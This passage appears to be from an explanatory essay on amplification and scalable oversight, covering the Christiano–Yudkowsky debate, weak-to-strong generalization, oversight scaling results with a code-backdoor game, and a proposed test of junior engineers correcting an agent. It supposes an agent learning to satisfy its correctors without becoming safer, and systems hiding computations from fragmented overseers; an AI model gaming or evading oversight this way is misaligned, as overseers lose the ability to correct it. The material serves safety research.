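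Christiano replies that he doesn't assume aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks a system becomes dangerous when something in it searches for harmful results, so he wants to start with weak agents that don't search for them, combine the agents in ways that don't introduce such a search, and repeat. He agrees that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search by following instructions, and that the approach would then have failed. He thinks the disagreement is about whether people can split up intellectual work without losing their understanding of it, and he wants to settle that question by experiment.

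In the billing software, each of the 2,000 readers might correctly report that their 1,000 lines are safe. But the payment module might delete a record that the backup module relies on, and no reader sees both. Checking every pair of pieces would take nearly two million comparisons, and checking every group of three would take about 1.3 billion. To find the fault, someone higher in the tree would have to think of asking about those two modules. A good summary would make that question easy to think of, but its writer has to know which details will matter to someone else.

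In the prize competition, Eric Langlois argued that limiting what each person sees may stop anyone from misleading that person, but the whole system could still carry out almost any computation hidden in its input. William Saunders added that people who see only fragments may be less able to notice such an attack. Wei Dai, who won the largest award, argued that people can't use some of their knowledge on small pieces of a task. A translator, for example, may understand a phrase only within its whole sentence. The same could be true of a person's sense of what it means to be helpful and leave the user in control, and Christiano needs every round to preserve that sense.

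Yudkowsky also objects to AlphaGo as a model for amplification. AlphaGo could be trained against a fixed standard because the rules of Go determine who has won. A group of people deciding whether a design is good can rely only on its own opinions, and more rounds of discussion won't necessarily make those opinions correct. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers.

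Bowkis and colleagues find a similar weakness in current proposals that split up judgements of an AI's safety. Splitting helps if each smaller question is easier than the original, but some still require difficult judgements. Combining the answers is also hard because their uncertainties are correlated. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that a new agent is safe. If all ten assume that Marks and colleagues are right about simulated characters, one mistake could undermine them all. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. Treating them as independent gives a one in ten billion chance that all ten are wrong, but if the shared assumption is the only thing that could be wrong, the chance is 10%.

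### Experiments with weaker supervisors

Researchers can test some of this today by letting a weak model supervise a strong one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. They compared the result with GPT-4 trained on correct answers:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

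If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on language tasks. It recovered more when the researchers changed the training to let it keep confident answers that contradicted its supervisor, and much less when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

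This was encouraging for drawing out a strong model's abilities, but it gives little support to imitation as a safety method. A perfect imitator would have copied the weak model's mistakes and recovered none of the gap. GPT-4 did better because it departed from its demonstrator, and in this test the departures were usually improvements. If the supervisor cannot judge a dangerous decision, developers would need other evidence that the departures were good. Burns and colleagues also used fixed sets of questions, so GPT-4's answers didn't affect which questions came next.

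In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the difference in ability between overseer and overseen grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other, including a debate and a search for a backdoor in code. They used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer if it passes.

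They estimated that if the final system were rated 400 points above the first overseer, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in a war game. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. The estimates fell further for stronger systems. The backdoor game most resembles the billing example, and its result is discouraging. But the stronger model in that game was trying to win, and an honest agent's mistakes might be easier to find.

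In some of these games, the stronger model's moves shape the states the overseer has to judge. But the games are short, and the stronger model doesn't learn from the overseer's corrections. Lauffer and colleagues' software agents did learn from corrections in states their own actions had produced, but the model correcting them was stronger than they were.

| Experiment | Supervisor weaker than the learner? | States the learner created? | Learns from corrections? |
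|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engels and colleagues | Yes | In part | No |
| Lauffer and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

Work from 2026 has not filled this gap. Bowkis and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which AI agents do their own research to raise the performance gap recovered, a measure that still requires questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually design such measures too, and that a hidden flaw in one would affect all the research that relied on it. The tests with impossible coding tasks let agents act over many steps, but they measure how honestly an agent behaves, not whether a weaker supervisor could correct it.

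Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight on tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. The non-experts supervise, and the experts supply the correct answers. Researchers could apply this design to software by having an agent build and maintain a program in a sealed test system for a month. Junior engineers, half of them with AI assistants, would correct the agent as it worked, and it would train on their corrections. Senior engineers would then read the whole program, taking as long as they needed.

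The researchers would count the serious faults the agent asked about, the ones the juniors understood, the corrections the agent applied to later work, and the faults that destroyed data before anyone noticed. They would repeat the test with more capable agents and the same juniors. If the assistants kept all four counts steady as the agents improved, that would be the first direct evidence that amplification can make up for a growing difference in ability. If the juniors' approval rate rose while the seniors found just as many serious faults, the agents would have learned to satisfy their correctors without becoming safer.
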